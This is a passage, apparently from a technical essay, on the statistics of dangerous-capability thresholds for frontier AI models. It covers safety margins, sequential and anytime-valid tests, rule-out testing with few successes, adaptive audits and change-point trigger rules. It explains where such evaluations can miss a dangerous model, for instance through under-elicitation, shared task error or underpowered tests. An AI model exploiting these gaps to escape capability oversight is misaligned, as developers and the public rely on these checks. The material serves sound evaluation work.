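| 3 | 2.5 points | 0 | 10 points | 5 months |
| 6 | 5 points | 10 points | 30 points | 15 months |

If new safeguards take two months to put in place, the growth term has to cover eight months instead of six, which adds another 4 points.

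If a developer underestimates how fast a capability grows, the margin may be too small. If the capability rises by 4 points a month instead of 2, a margin of 20 points no longer covers even the growth between two tests. In the worst case, the chance that the last test before the crossing sets off the trigger falls from 95% to 22%. Averaged over all possible crossing dates, it falls from 99% to about 81%. A cautious developer would therefore use the fastest plausible growth rate to set the margin, even though this makes early triggers more common.

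### Guard bands in measurement standards

Engineers use a similar margin, called a guard band, when they check whether a product meets a legal or technical limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces JCGM 106, the international guide on the subject. If an inspector simply compares a measurement with the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% when the measurement is very close to the limit. Under guarded acceptance, the inspector accepts only products that measure some distance inside the limit. A common rule sets this distance at twice the standard uncertainty, which keeps the chance that an accepted product breaks the limit at or below 2.3%.

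In the worked example, twice the standard error would be 10 points, close to the 8.2 points the margin includes for noise. The other 12 points have no counterpart in the guide, because a manufactured part doesn't become more dangerous between inspections.

Guard bands can also protect against false alarms. OIML calls this guarded rejection and gives the example of a 100 km/h speed limit. If the radar's standard uncertainty is 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should act only on readings of about 107 km/h or more. A safety margin on a capability trigger has the opposite effect, because the trigger fires before there is clear evidence that the model has crossed the threshold.

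The guide also assumes that inspectors have corrected for every significant systematic error they know about. In another of its examples, a laboratory that tests animal products for a banned steroid checks its method by adding a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples and measuring them. AI developers can rarely run an equivalent check, because they seldom have a model whose full dangerous capability they already know. That makes the allowance for bias the hardest part of the margin to estimate.

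### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy included a safety margin: the company aimed to design tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation that would produce an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

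In the worst case, a model would be just below the trigger line at one test and have four times as much effective compute at the next. The sixfold buffer would then leave only a factor of 1.5 before the threshold, and Anthropic intended that margin to let training continue during the evaluations. Even if the whole margin had been available for measurement error, 95% protection would have required an unbiased estimate of effective compute with a standard error of no more than about 28%.

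In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this sixfold buffer. It wrote that its methods "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The new policy replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test results.

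Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can rely on such buffers. A buffer works only if weaker warning signs appear well before the dangerous capability, but the gap may be smaller than expected, or both may appear together. A better elicitation method could also raise both at once. This objection is strongest when the warning sign is a different ability from the dangerous one. If the developer uses a lower score on the same kind of task, the order is more predictable, but a large enough jump between two tests can still skip the whole margin.

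The 2024 policy also extended the interval for improvements made after initial training from three months to six and kept the fourfold compute trigger. Anthropic had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and said the extra time allowed better elicitation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

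By the margin formula, a longer interval between evaluations can reduce the margin if the extra time is used to improve elicitation. At 2 points of growth a month, three extra months add 6 points to the margin, so it shrinks overall only if better elicitation reduces the bias by more than 6 points. The gaps between scaffolds show that such a reduction is possible. But a developer knows the added time exactly and can only estimate how much bias the extra work has removed.

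A developer can also test at a longer interval by default and shorten it when a model is close to a threshold. Under version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tested after a fourfold increase in effective compute by default, but if a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to a smaller increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

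## Testing one model in stages until the answer is clear

When a score lands close to the threshold, the developer can often run more trials on the same model. A finished model doesn't change between trials, so pooling the results makes the estimate more precise. Testing in stages can also save money, because a clear answer may come early. But the developer needs a rule for when to stop. The most natural rule, stopping as soon as the result is statistically significant, leads to far more errors than most people expect.

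### Stopping at the first significant result

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, for example that a model solves 30% of tasks of a certain kind. The tester rejects the hypothesis if a result at least as far from 30% as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time when the hypothesis is true. With many trials, this means a score more than 1.96 standard errors from 30%. The 5% error rate holds for one test on a number of trials chosen in advance. A tester who checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result has a higher error rate, because each check is another chance to reject a true hypothesis.

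Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, worked out how quickly the error grows. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures for equally spaced checks:

| Number of checks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one significant result when the null hypothesis is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
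| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Ten checks on ten separate sets of trials would have a 40% chance of at least one false result. Here the chance is lower because each check includes all the earlier trials.

The last row of the table is a first-passage result. If the null hypothesis is true, the number of successes after *n* trials minus the number expected is a random walk without drift. The significance line lies 1.96 standard deviations from zero, so its distance from zero grows with *√n*, as does the typical spread of the walk. Once the number of trials has grown a hundredfold, the old trials contribute little to the current result, and the walk has a nearly independent chance of being beyond the line. The number of such chances is unlimited, so the walk eventually crosses. The same is true at three standard deviations or any other fixed multiple, although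 the wait can be extremely long.

Statisticians have warned since the 1940s against stopping a test at the first significant result. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. In AI testing, a tester who looks for danger and stops at the first score significantly above the threshold will produce false triggers, while one who hopes to release the model and stops at the first score significantly below it will miss crossings.

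### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced a test that compares two specific hypotheses and allows a check after every trial. Suppose the threshold is a pass rate of 0.5, and the developer wants to distinguish a model at that level from a safe one at 0.3. A success is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. A failure is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, times as likely. Multiplying these factors over all the trials so far gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the higher rate explains the results.

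It is easier to add logarithms. Each success adds 0.51 to the total and each failure subtracts 0.34. The developer keeps testing until the total reaches an upper or lower bound, then concludes that the rate is 0.5 if it reached the upper bound and 0.3 if it reached the lower one.

The permitted error rates determine the bounds. Let *α* be the chance of concluding 0.5 when the rate is 0.3, and *β* the chance of concluding 0.3 when it is 0.5. If the ratio stops exactly at an upper bound *A*, the results that led there are *A* times as likely under 0.5 as under 0.3. Adding up all the ways of reaching that bound, their total probability is *1 − β* under 0.5 and *α* under 0.3. The same argument applies to the lower bound *B*, so

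*A = (1 − β)/α* and *B = β/(1 − α)*.

With both error rates set at 5%, *A* is 19 and *B* is 1/19, and their natural logarithms are +2.94 and −2.94. Six successes in a row reach the upper bound, and nine failures in a row reach the lower one.

The average number of trials follows from the drift. If the true rate is 0.5, the total rises by 0.087 per trial on average. It ends at +2.94 in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in the other 5%, so its average final value is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.087 gives about 30 trials. A test with the same error rates and a fixed number of trials needs

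*n = [1.64 · (√(0.3 · 0.7) + √(0.5 · 0.5)) / 0.2]²*,

or about 62. The same calculation for other true rates gives these results:

| True pass rate | Chance of concluding 0.5 | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 18 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 32 |
| 0.4 | 52% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 30 |
| 0.6 | 99.7% | 17 |

Models far from the line need few trials. For a model near 0.4, the total has almost no drift and wanders between the bounds, like the share price in the investor's example. A single run can easily take more than 62 trials, and the test is about equally likely to reach either conclusion. A developer who can't accept that for a model at 0.4 has to bring the two hypotheses closer together, which requires more trials.

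The total usually jumps slightly past a bound. By Siegmund's correction for overshoot, this raises the average number of trials from 30 to about 34 at a true rate of 0.5, and from 50 to about 59 at a true rate of 0.4. It also lowers the error rates to about 4%. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) points out that some statistical software uses the approximate bounds.

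Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, when either of the two hypotheses is true, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer trials on average. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates a related bound by Wald for pass-or-fail data. For 5% errors and these two rates, the bound gives minimum averages of 32 and 30 trials, the same as in the table. Overshoot accounts for the trials above these minimums, so a better stopping rule could save only a few.

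### Checking in batches

Checking after every answer is impractical when experts grade the answers in batches. Organisers of medical trials have the same problem, since data often come in from several hospitals and a committee meets a few times a year. In a survey of cancer trials that Pocock reported, 33 of 40 investigators analysed results before the trial ended, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

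In a group-sequential design, the organisers fix the number of analyses beforehand and use a stricter significance level for each, so that the overall error stays at 5%. The main designs differ in how they distribute this error. For five analyses, *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives these levels:

| Design | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
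| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |
| Haybittle-Peto (approximate) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Pocock's line is a fixed number of standard errors from the null hypothesis, so it widens with *√n* like the ordinary significance line, but is further out. The O'Brien-Fleming line stays at a fixed height on the random walk's own scale. By the reflection principle, even checking continuously against this line only doubles the chance of a crossing, compared with a single check at the end. The design can therefore use nearly the full 5% significance level at the last analysis.

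Pocock illustrated his design with a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations and included five analyses. By the fifth analysis, tumours had responded in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good, was about 0.04. This would have been significant in a single planned test, but with five analyses the p-value had to be below 0.0158. Pocock called the apparent advantage interesting but inconclusive.

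The savings depend on whether there is a real effect. In the textbook's example with three analyses and 90% power, Pocock's design needs on average 72% as many trials as a fixed test if the effect is real, but 114% as many if there is none. The O'Brien-Fleming design needs 80% and 101%, respectively. A developer who expects most models to be close to the null hypothesis would therefore do better with O'Brien-Fleming, and one who expects large differences would do better with Pocock.

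Both designs assume evenly spaced analyses. An alpha-spending function relaxes this assumption by specifying how much of the 5% the organisers may use by the time they have collected a given share of the planned data. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots in stroke patients, which planned for 690 participants and set a significance level of 0.0125 for the first analysis. After 174 participants the p-value was 0.004, and the investigators stopped enrolling. Organisers can also stop when success has become unlikely. A trial of intensive glucose control after strokes stopped for this reason after 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients.

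An AI developer could use the same approach with 500 tasks in five batches of 100, but should not report the pass rate at the stopping point as an ordinary estimate. Tests tend to stop early when chance has pushed the results further from the null hypothesis. In a simulation in the textbook, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate among trials with a significant result was 0.53. In an extreme case, Wald's test can end after six straight successes, which give a pass rate of 100% even if the true rate is 50%.

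### Bets that allow the tester to stop at any time

Group-sequential designs require a plan, but developers often can't say beforehand how many trials they will run, because a deadline may move or a surprising result may prompt more testing. More recent methods, which are based on betting against the null hypothesis, let the tester stop or continue at any point, for any reason, without exceeding the permitted error rate.

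To test the hypothesis that a model's pass rate is at most 0.3, a bettor can start with one dollar and stake two sevenths of it on a success in the first trial, at odds of 7 to 3, which are fair for an event with a 30% chance. A success brings the total to $1.67 and a failure reduces it to $0.71. If the true rate is 0.3, the average after one trial is *0.3 × 1.67 + 0.7 × 0.71*, or one dollar. If the rate is lower, the bettor loses money on average. The bettor then stakes the same share of the current total on each later trial. Twelve successes in 20 trials turn the dollar into about $31, which would be very unlikely if the hypothesis were true.

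The running total is an e-process: a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an average of at most 1 under the null hypothesis whenever the tester stops. Ville's inequality limits how often it can become large:

*P(the total ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α*.

If the total reached $20 more than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis, a bettor who stopped at $20 would end with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible in a fair game. A tester who rejects the hypothesis at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false rejection, however many trials there are and however often the tester checks the total.

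This bet is Wald's likelihood ratio in another form, with the same factors of 1.67 and 0.71, but it has no lower bound at which the tester has to give up. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) give the average number of trials needed to reach a total of *b* as roughly log *b* divided by the average gain in the logarithm of the total per trial. For a model at 0.5 this is 3.00/0.087, or about 34 trials, only slightly more than Wald's test needs.

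A badly chosen bet can take a very long time to reach $20, however. If the true rate is 0.4, a bettor who plays as if it were 0.5 needs about 1,200 trials on average, while one who plays for 0.4 needs about 130. The tester doesn't know the true rate, so Ramdas and colleagues describe spreading the money over many possible rates. The bets near the true rate grow fastest and eventually make up most of the total.

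The same method yields a range for the pass rate. The tester bets against every possible rate at once and keeps those against which the total has not yet reached $20. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every point in the testing. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one number of trials chosen in advance. Ramdas, in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*, a 2025 tutorial, gives an explicit formula. For pass rates it becomes the observed rate plus or minus

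*0.855 · √[(log log(2n) + 0.72 · log(10.4/α)) / n]*.

After 400 trials, the confidence sequence extends about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 5 for an ordinary interval at a pass rate of 50%. Sequences based on well-chosen bets are considerably narrower. The iterated logarithm makes the sequence widen relative to the standard error just fast enough that the random walk may never leave it.

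The guarantee holds only if the assumptions behind the bet are true. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor of this kind that was meant to detect changes in forecasting data. Its false alarm rate was supposed to be at most 5% if the data were exchangeable, meaning that their order carried no information. On artificial exchangeable data, it raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On real data with no added disturbance, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, because consecutive observations depended on one another. AI testers who run all the tasks on one topic in a row, or whose servers are slower at certain times of day, could have a similar problem. Drawing tasks in random order removes part of this problem.

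### Who has to prove what

All these tests start from a null hypothesis, and the choice of hypothesis determines what happens to a model when the evidence is weak. In a rule-in test, the developer assumes the model is below the threshold and acts only if the results contradict this. In a rule-out test, the developer assumes the model is at or above the threshold and needs evidence that it is below.

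Suppose the threshold is 50% and the developer runs 50 independent tasks. At the 5% level, a rule-in test needs at least 32 successes to show that the model is above the threshold, and a rule-out test needs 18 or fewer to show that it is below. A model that solves 22 tasks, or 44%, meets neither condition. It would go ahead without stronger safeguards under a rule-in policy but would need them under a rule-out policy. Anthropic's 2025 policy required developers to show that a model was below the threshold before clearing it.

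The choice also affects the incentive to test. Small, noisy tests rarely prove anything, so under a rule-in policy they benefit a developer who would rather not trigger the threshold. If clearance requires proof, the same developer has a reason to run more trials. Wald's test is less sensitive to the choice because it controls both errors, but the developer must still decide which two pass rates to compare and how serious each error is.

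### What follows from no successes at all

Rule-out tests often end with no successes, and it is tempting to conclude that the model can't do the task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The highest rate at which this chance is still 5% is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%, and a hundred in a row with a rate of up to about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row.

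These limits give little assurance against an attacker who can keep trying. If the true success rate were at the upper limit, the developer would have had a 5% chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts, so an attacker who also made *n* attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 10% chance of success, the developer must show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.1%, which takes more than 2,800 failures in a row.

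The attempts must also be independent. If a model fails 50 tasks six times each, the 300 failures give an upper limit of 1% under the formula. But if the model either always solves a task or never does, the repetitions add no information and the limit is about 6%. Testing several capabilities also raises the limit. With five capabilities and an overall error rate of 5%, the Bonferroni correction allows 1% for each, and 3/*n* becomes 4.6/*n*.

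Requiring zero successes can also be too strict for a safe model. Twenty-nine straight failures show at the 5% level that a model's success rate is below 10%, but a model with a true rate of 2% would get through 29 trials without a success only 56% of the time. A test of fixed length needs 89 trials, with up to four successes allowed, to clear that model at least 95% of the time while clearing a model with a true rate of 10% or more at most 5% of the time.

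In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) apply this reasoning to AI evaluations. They treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided test of whether its success rate is below a threshold, and derive exact tests and their power for any number of trials and successes. They also derive a version of Wald's test that keeps the same error rates but needs up to 40% fewer trials on average if the model lacks the capability. The example above shows a similar saving. If the true rate is 2%, Wald's test of 2% against 10% reaches a conclusion after about 52 trials on average, 42% fewer than the fixed test. Thirty-five failures in a row are enough to clear the model, and each success cancels out about 19 failures.

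Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too little power at the thresholds their policy claims implied. This is unsurprising for tests with only a few dozen expensive tasks, since 20 failures in 20 attempts can't exclude a success rate of 10%. A sequential test only cuts the number of trials needed to rule out a low rate by about half, whereas ruling out a rate of 1% instead of 10% takes about ten times as many trials.

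### Audits that choose the next question

The tests so far draw tasks at random, whereas a red-teamer looks for weak spots and decides what to try next after seeing how the model responded. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), an auditor searches for a failure mode, meaning a group of inputs on which a model's average score is below a required level. The group must make up at least a set share of all inputs, 5% in the experiments. Inputs chosen this way can't be used to estimate the model's average performance, but the auditor can still bet on whether such a group exists.

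The method runs two bets. The first is against the hypothesis that the model has no failure mode, and the auditor wins money when the chosen inputs produce more errors than the required level allows. The second is against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of *m* observations. The model passes the audit if the second bet reaches $20.

The two bets can't end equally soon. The model can fail at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that before the *m*-th observation no valid method can pass a sound model more often than the permitted error rate, because the auditor might still find a problem. Clearing a model therefore takes the whole budget and usually some observations beyond it.

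Zhou and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using simulated models and 100 runs per setting. Some of the models had an artificial weakness in chemistry, especially at the more advanced levels. An auditor that used earlier answers to choose its next questions found weaknesses much more reliably than auditors with a fixed plan. An auditor given the weakness's location in advance needed as few as 15 to 25 observations.

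A second experiment audited a language model that extracted information about patients' social circumstances from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, so it fell short in at least one. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without access to the category labels.

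For dangerous capabilities, the auditor would have to look instead for a kind of task on which the model does too well. The most relevant finding for this purpose is that the auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had a weakness. The statistics were still correct, because those strategies didn't find the weakness. Passing shows that a model is sound everywhere only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists. In the same way, a red team that doesn't know how to bring out a capability can clear a dangerous model with a valid error rate.

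*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of estimating a new model's score on a fixed set of questions without asking all of them. The method uses earlier models' results to predict which questions the new one will answer correctly. It then chooses questions that should narrow a 95% confidence sequence quickly, and stops once the sequence is narrow enough.

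They tried several ways of choosing questions on simulated models and sets of 500 questions, with target widths from 5 to 15 percentage points. None was best in every case, and choosing questions at random was often competitive. Predictions from earlier models helped less when the new model had different strengths. A new frontier model may well have different strengths, so random sampling looks like a sensible default for tests near a capability threshold.

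Two limitations matter for thresholds. First, the version used in the experiments checks only a grid of possible scores. Hsu and Shekhar warn that this version doesn't guarantee 95% coverage in general, although its coverage in their simulations was consistent with 95%. Second, the confidence sequence covers only benchmark accuracy, the score on those 500 questions, whereas a capability threshold nearly always concerns generalized accuracy.

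### Errors that more trials can't remove

Sequential methods control sampling error, but a test with the wrong tasks or poor prompting still measures the wrong pass rate. In the buffer-overflow test from the previous section, a better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 5% to 71%. With the original set-up and independent trials, Wald's test of 0.3 against 0.5 would have wrongly classified the model as being at the safe level after only about ten trials on average.

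Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation, consistent testing procedures, suitable baselines and analysis of statistical uncertainty among the things that make a capability assessment valid. No stopping rule can make up for problems with the first three.

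A developer can still allow for under-elicitation in the test. If the threshold is 50% and poor prompting might lower the model's score by 10 points, the rule-out test has to show that the model's pass rate in the tested setup is below 40%. On 50 tasks, the model is then cleared only if it succeeds on 13 or fewer, instead of 18 or fewer. More trials would let a model with a 35% pass rate in that setup meet this stricter standard, but the 10-point estimate has to come from experiments with different prompts, tools and scaffolds.

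## Trigger rules that combine results from successive models

Successive models have different true levels, so a developer can't pool their scores as it can with repeated tests of one model. In the running example, where the true level rises by half a standard error per look and reaches the line at look 8, the expected average of the latest four scores is 0.75 standard errors below the newest model's true level, so a trigger based on that average would lag by a look and a half. The tests also change as the old ones become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) partly addresses this with a method that puts models tested on different benchmarks on one numerical scale.

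Earlier scores are still informative, because a capability that was just below the threshold at the last evaluation is probably close to it now. Statisticians study how to use such information in a field called quickest detection. In the problem that Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011) describe in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, observations arrive one at a time, their distribution changes at an unknown moment, and the observer wants to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change without raising too many false alarms before it. Four rules cover most of what a developer could reasonably do.

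### An immediate second test

The simplest rule is to test a model again as soon as it scores above the line, and to act only if the second score is above the line as well. If *pₖ* is the chance that one reading at look *k* reaches the line, and the two readings have independent errors, the chance of a trigger at that look is

*pₖ²*.

For a model one standard error below the line, this rule reduces the risk of a false trigger from 16% to 2.5%. It also reduces the chance of detecting a model exactly at the line from 50% to 25%. Most looks need no second test, so the developer in the running example runs fewer than two extra tests on average before the trigger.

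The second reading must not share any major source of error with the first. If half of the error variance comes from the choice of tasks, a model whose true score is one standard error below the threshold, and which has scored above it by chance, has a 39% chance of doing so again on the same tasks, compared with 16% on new ones. A different kind of test, such as one of OpenAI's deep dives with human experts, is better still, because it doesn't use the automated tests' tasks or graders.

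Confirmation takes time, but the developer can protect the model in the meantime, as OpenAI did during the 25 days between the alarm over Astra and its confirmation. The model is then already protected if the first reading proves correct, while a false reading leads to a few weeks of unnecessary precautions.

### Two consecutive models above the line

A developer can instead wait for the next model. Let *rₖ* be the number of consecutive models up to look *k* that have scored above the line. The update is

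*rₖ = rₖ₋₁ + 1* if *Yₖ ≥ c*, and *rₖ = 0* otherwise,

and the developer acts when *rₖ* reaches 2. This needs no extra testing, and an isolated lucky score has no effect.

The rule assumes that models arrive often and improve in small steps. If one model jumps three standard errors past the line, its score will almost certainly be above the line, but the rule can't trigger until the next model arrives. By then the first model may have been on the market for months. The rule also assumes that the two models' errors are independent, whereas Wang's comparison of models on shared tests implied a correlation of about 0.5.

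### The cumulative sum

Both of these rules ignore how far a score is from the line. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, takes this into account. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the general form. Each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the same quantity that Wald's test adds up within one model, and whenever the total falls below zero it returns to zero:

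*Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ₋₁ + log Λₖ)*.

Here *Λₖ* is the probability of the reading at the level the developer wants to catch, divided by its probability at the level the developer considers safe. For normal errors, this is equivalent to adding up how far each score lies above a reference value *r*:

*Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + (Yₖ − r)/σ)*.

The developer acts when *Cₖ* reaches a limit *h*. Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that the best reference value, *r*, is halfway between the safe level and the level the rule should detect. If these levels are one standard error below and one standard error above the line, *r* equals the line.

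Suppose the limit *h* is 1 and four successive models score −0.4, +0.5, −0.1 and +0.7 standard errors relative to the line. The sums after each model are 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.1, so the last model sets off the trigger, even though no single score was a full standard error above the line and no two consecutive scores were above it. Resetting negative sums to zero matters because otherwise years of low scores from weak models would build up a large negative total, which a dangerous model would have to cancel before the sum could reach *h*.

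CUSUM assumes that the capability level jumps once, from a known safe level to a known dangerous one, and that errors are independent. A capability that rises gradually to the capability threshold doesn't fit the first assumption well. An error shared across evaluations is a bigger problem, because the sum adds it again at every evaluation. A model that stays one standard error below the threshold triggers this CUSUM after about 35 evaluations on average, or about 5 if the tasks are one standard error too easy.

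### A filter for the probability of a crossing

The last rule keeps a running probability that the true level is above the line. In the version due to the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, the level is again either safe or dangerous, and there is a fixed chance *ρ* that the crossing happens between one look and the next. If *p* is the probability after the last look, the update has two steps:

*q = p + (1 − p)ρ*, then *new p = qΛ / (qΛ + 1 − q)*.

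The first step allows for a crossing since the last evaluation, and the second applies Bayes' rule to the new score. Suppose *p* is 10%, *ρ* is 10%, and the two levels are again one standard error on either side of the line. A score half a standard error above the line is 2.7 times as likely at the dangerous level, so it raises the probability to 39%. Another such score raises it to 69%.

Shiryaev proved that acting when this probability reaches a suitable limit gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. The proof requires a fixed *ρ*, which means that a crossing, if it has not happened already, is as likely at the first look as at the fortieth. This assumption fits poorly with a capability that has been rising towards the threshold for years.

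A filter that tracks the level itself is more natural here. Let *mₖ* be the estimate of the true level after look *k*, and *g* the assumed growth per look. If growth is steady and the starting level unknown, the estimate is

*mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + g + (1/k)(Yₖ − mₖ₋₁ − g)*,

starting from *m₁ = Y₁*. The probability that the level is at or above the threshold is then

*Φ((mₖ − L)√k / σ)*.

This is a simple case of the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track aircraft and spacecraft from noisy signals. The filter adds to each old score the growth expected since it was measured, so that old scores can count towards the estimate for the newest model. After nine looks, the standard error of the estimate is a third of a single reading's. If real growth is uneven, newer scores should get more weight than *1/k*, and precision improves less.

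The filter's weak point is its assumed growth rate, *g*. In the running example, the true growth is 0.5 standard errors per look, and a filter that assumes this value and acts at a probability of 50% triggers early 9% of the time. If it assumes a growth rate of 1, it triggers early more than 99% of the time. If it assumes 0.25, it has still not triggered after look 9 in 93% of cases. A developer can estimate the growth rate from the same scores, but this removes much of the filter's advantage. At look 7, the standard error of the estimated level rises from 0.38 to 0.68, and the chance of a false result at that look rises from 9% to 23%.

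### The rules on the running example

The next table shows how each rule performs on the same rising capability with independent errors. CUSUM has its reference value at the line and a limit of 1. The filter acts at 50% and uses the correct growth rate.

| Rule | Trigger before the true crossing | No trigger after look 9 | Average look of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above the line | 47% | 8% | 7.5 |
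| Immediate second test, fresh tasks | 12% | 34% | 9.0 |
| Two consecutive models | 6% | 58% | 9.8 |
| CUSUM | 11% | 44% | 9.2 |
| Filter with the correct growth rate | 9% | 7% | 8.5 |

Apart from the filter, every rule that reduces false triggers makes late detection much more common. Requiring two consecutive models to reach the threshold nearly eliminates false triggers, but more than half the time the rule still hasn't triggered after the capability has been at or above the threshold for two evaluations. The filter seems to avoid this trade-off only because it starts with information that no developer has.

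To recover the time lost to confirmation, a developer has to lower the trigger line further than the safety margin already requires. Each cell of this table gives the chance of a trigger before the true crossing, followed by the chance of no trigger after look 9.

| Rule | Line lowered by half a standard error | Line lowered by one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate second test, fresh tasks | 34%, 10% | 66%, 1% |
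| Two consecutive models | 19%, 30% | 42%, 11% |
| CUSUM | 28%, 17% | 56%, 3% |

If the line is lowered by one standard error, requiring two consecutive models to cross it gives 42% and 11%, close to the 47% and 8% of the one-reading rule at the original line. The requirement alone therefore achieves little that a higher line wouldn't. The immediate second test does somewhat better because it adds new data, giving 34% and 10% with the line lowered by half a standard error.

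*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found something similar for alarms that check a language model's answer token by token for signs of failure. Requiring up to 64 consecutive flags allowed a lower threshold at the same false alarm rate, so more tokens were flagged. But the first alarm came no earlier, because it could not sound until the full run of flags was complete.

In Google's cyber evaluations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which quotes the company's own card. Google kept its protections in place. The alert threshold is deliberately set low to give warning, so two consecutive models reaching it can be what the developer intended, and a third would still not show that the critical level had been reached.

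None of these rules removes error that all the tests share. Tasks that are one standard error too easy have the same effect as a line set one standard error too low. They raise early triggers from 12% to 66% for the immediate second test and from 6% to 42% for two consecutive models. The increase is largest for the filter, from 9% to 91%. At look 7, when the capability is still below the line, the filter's estimated probability that it is above the line is typically about 91%.

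Rerunning the same tasks is a milder case. Suppose each model gets new tasks, half of the error variance comes from the tasks, and the testers confirm a high score by rerunning the tasks that produced it. Early triggers then occur 23% of the time instead of 12%, so the confirmation is about half as effective at preventing false triggers. The chance of no trigger after look 9 is also 23%.

### What CUSUM is optimal for

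The usual measure of false alarms in this field is the average run length, which is the average number of looks before a false alarm if the change never happens. For a model that stays one standard error below the line, the average run length is 6 looks with the one-reading rule, 40 with an immediate second test, 46 with two consecutive models and 35 with the CUSUM in the table. After a jump to one standard error above the line, CUSUM takes 1.8 looks on average to trigger, and the two-model rule takes 2.6.

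In 1971, Gary Lorden asked which rule has the shortest delay among those whose average run length is at least some value *γ*. He measured the delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the worst moment and follows the least helpful observations. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that he analyzed CUSUM using a collection of one-sided hypothesis tests and showed that it is nearly the best rule when *γ* is very large. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that it is exactly the best for every *γ* above 1.

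For large *γ*, the shortest achievable delay is about

*log γ / D*,

where *D* is the average information in one observation after the change. For normal readings whose level jumps by *δ* standard errors, *D* is *δ²/2*, so a jump half as large takes roughly four times as long to detect.

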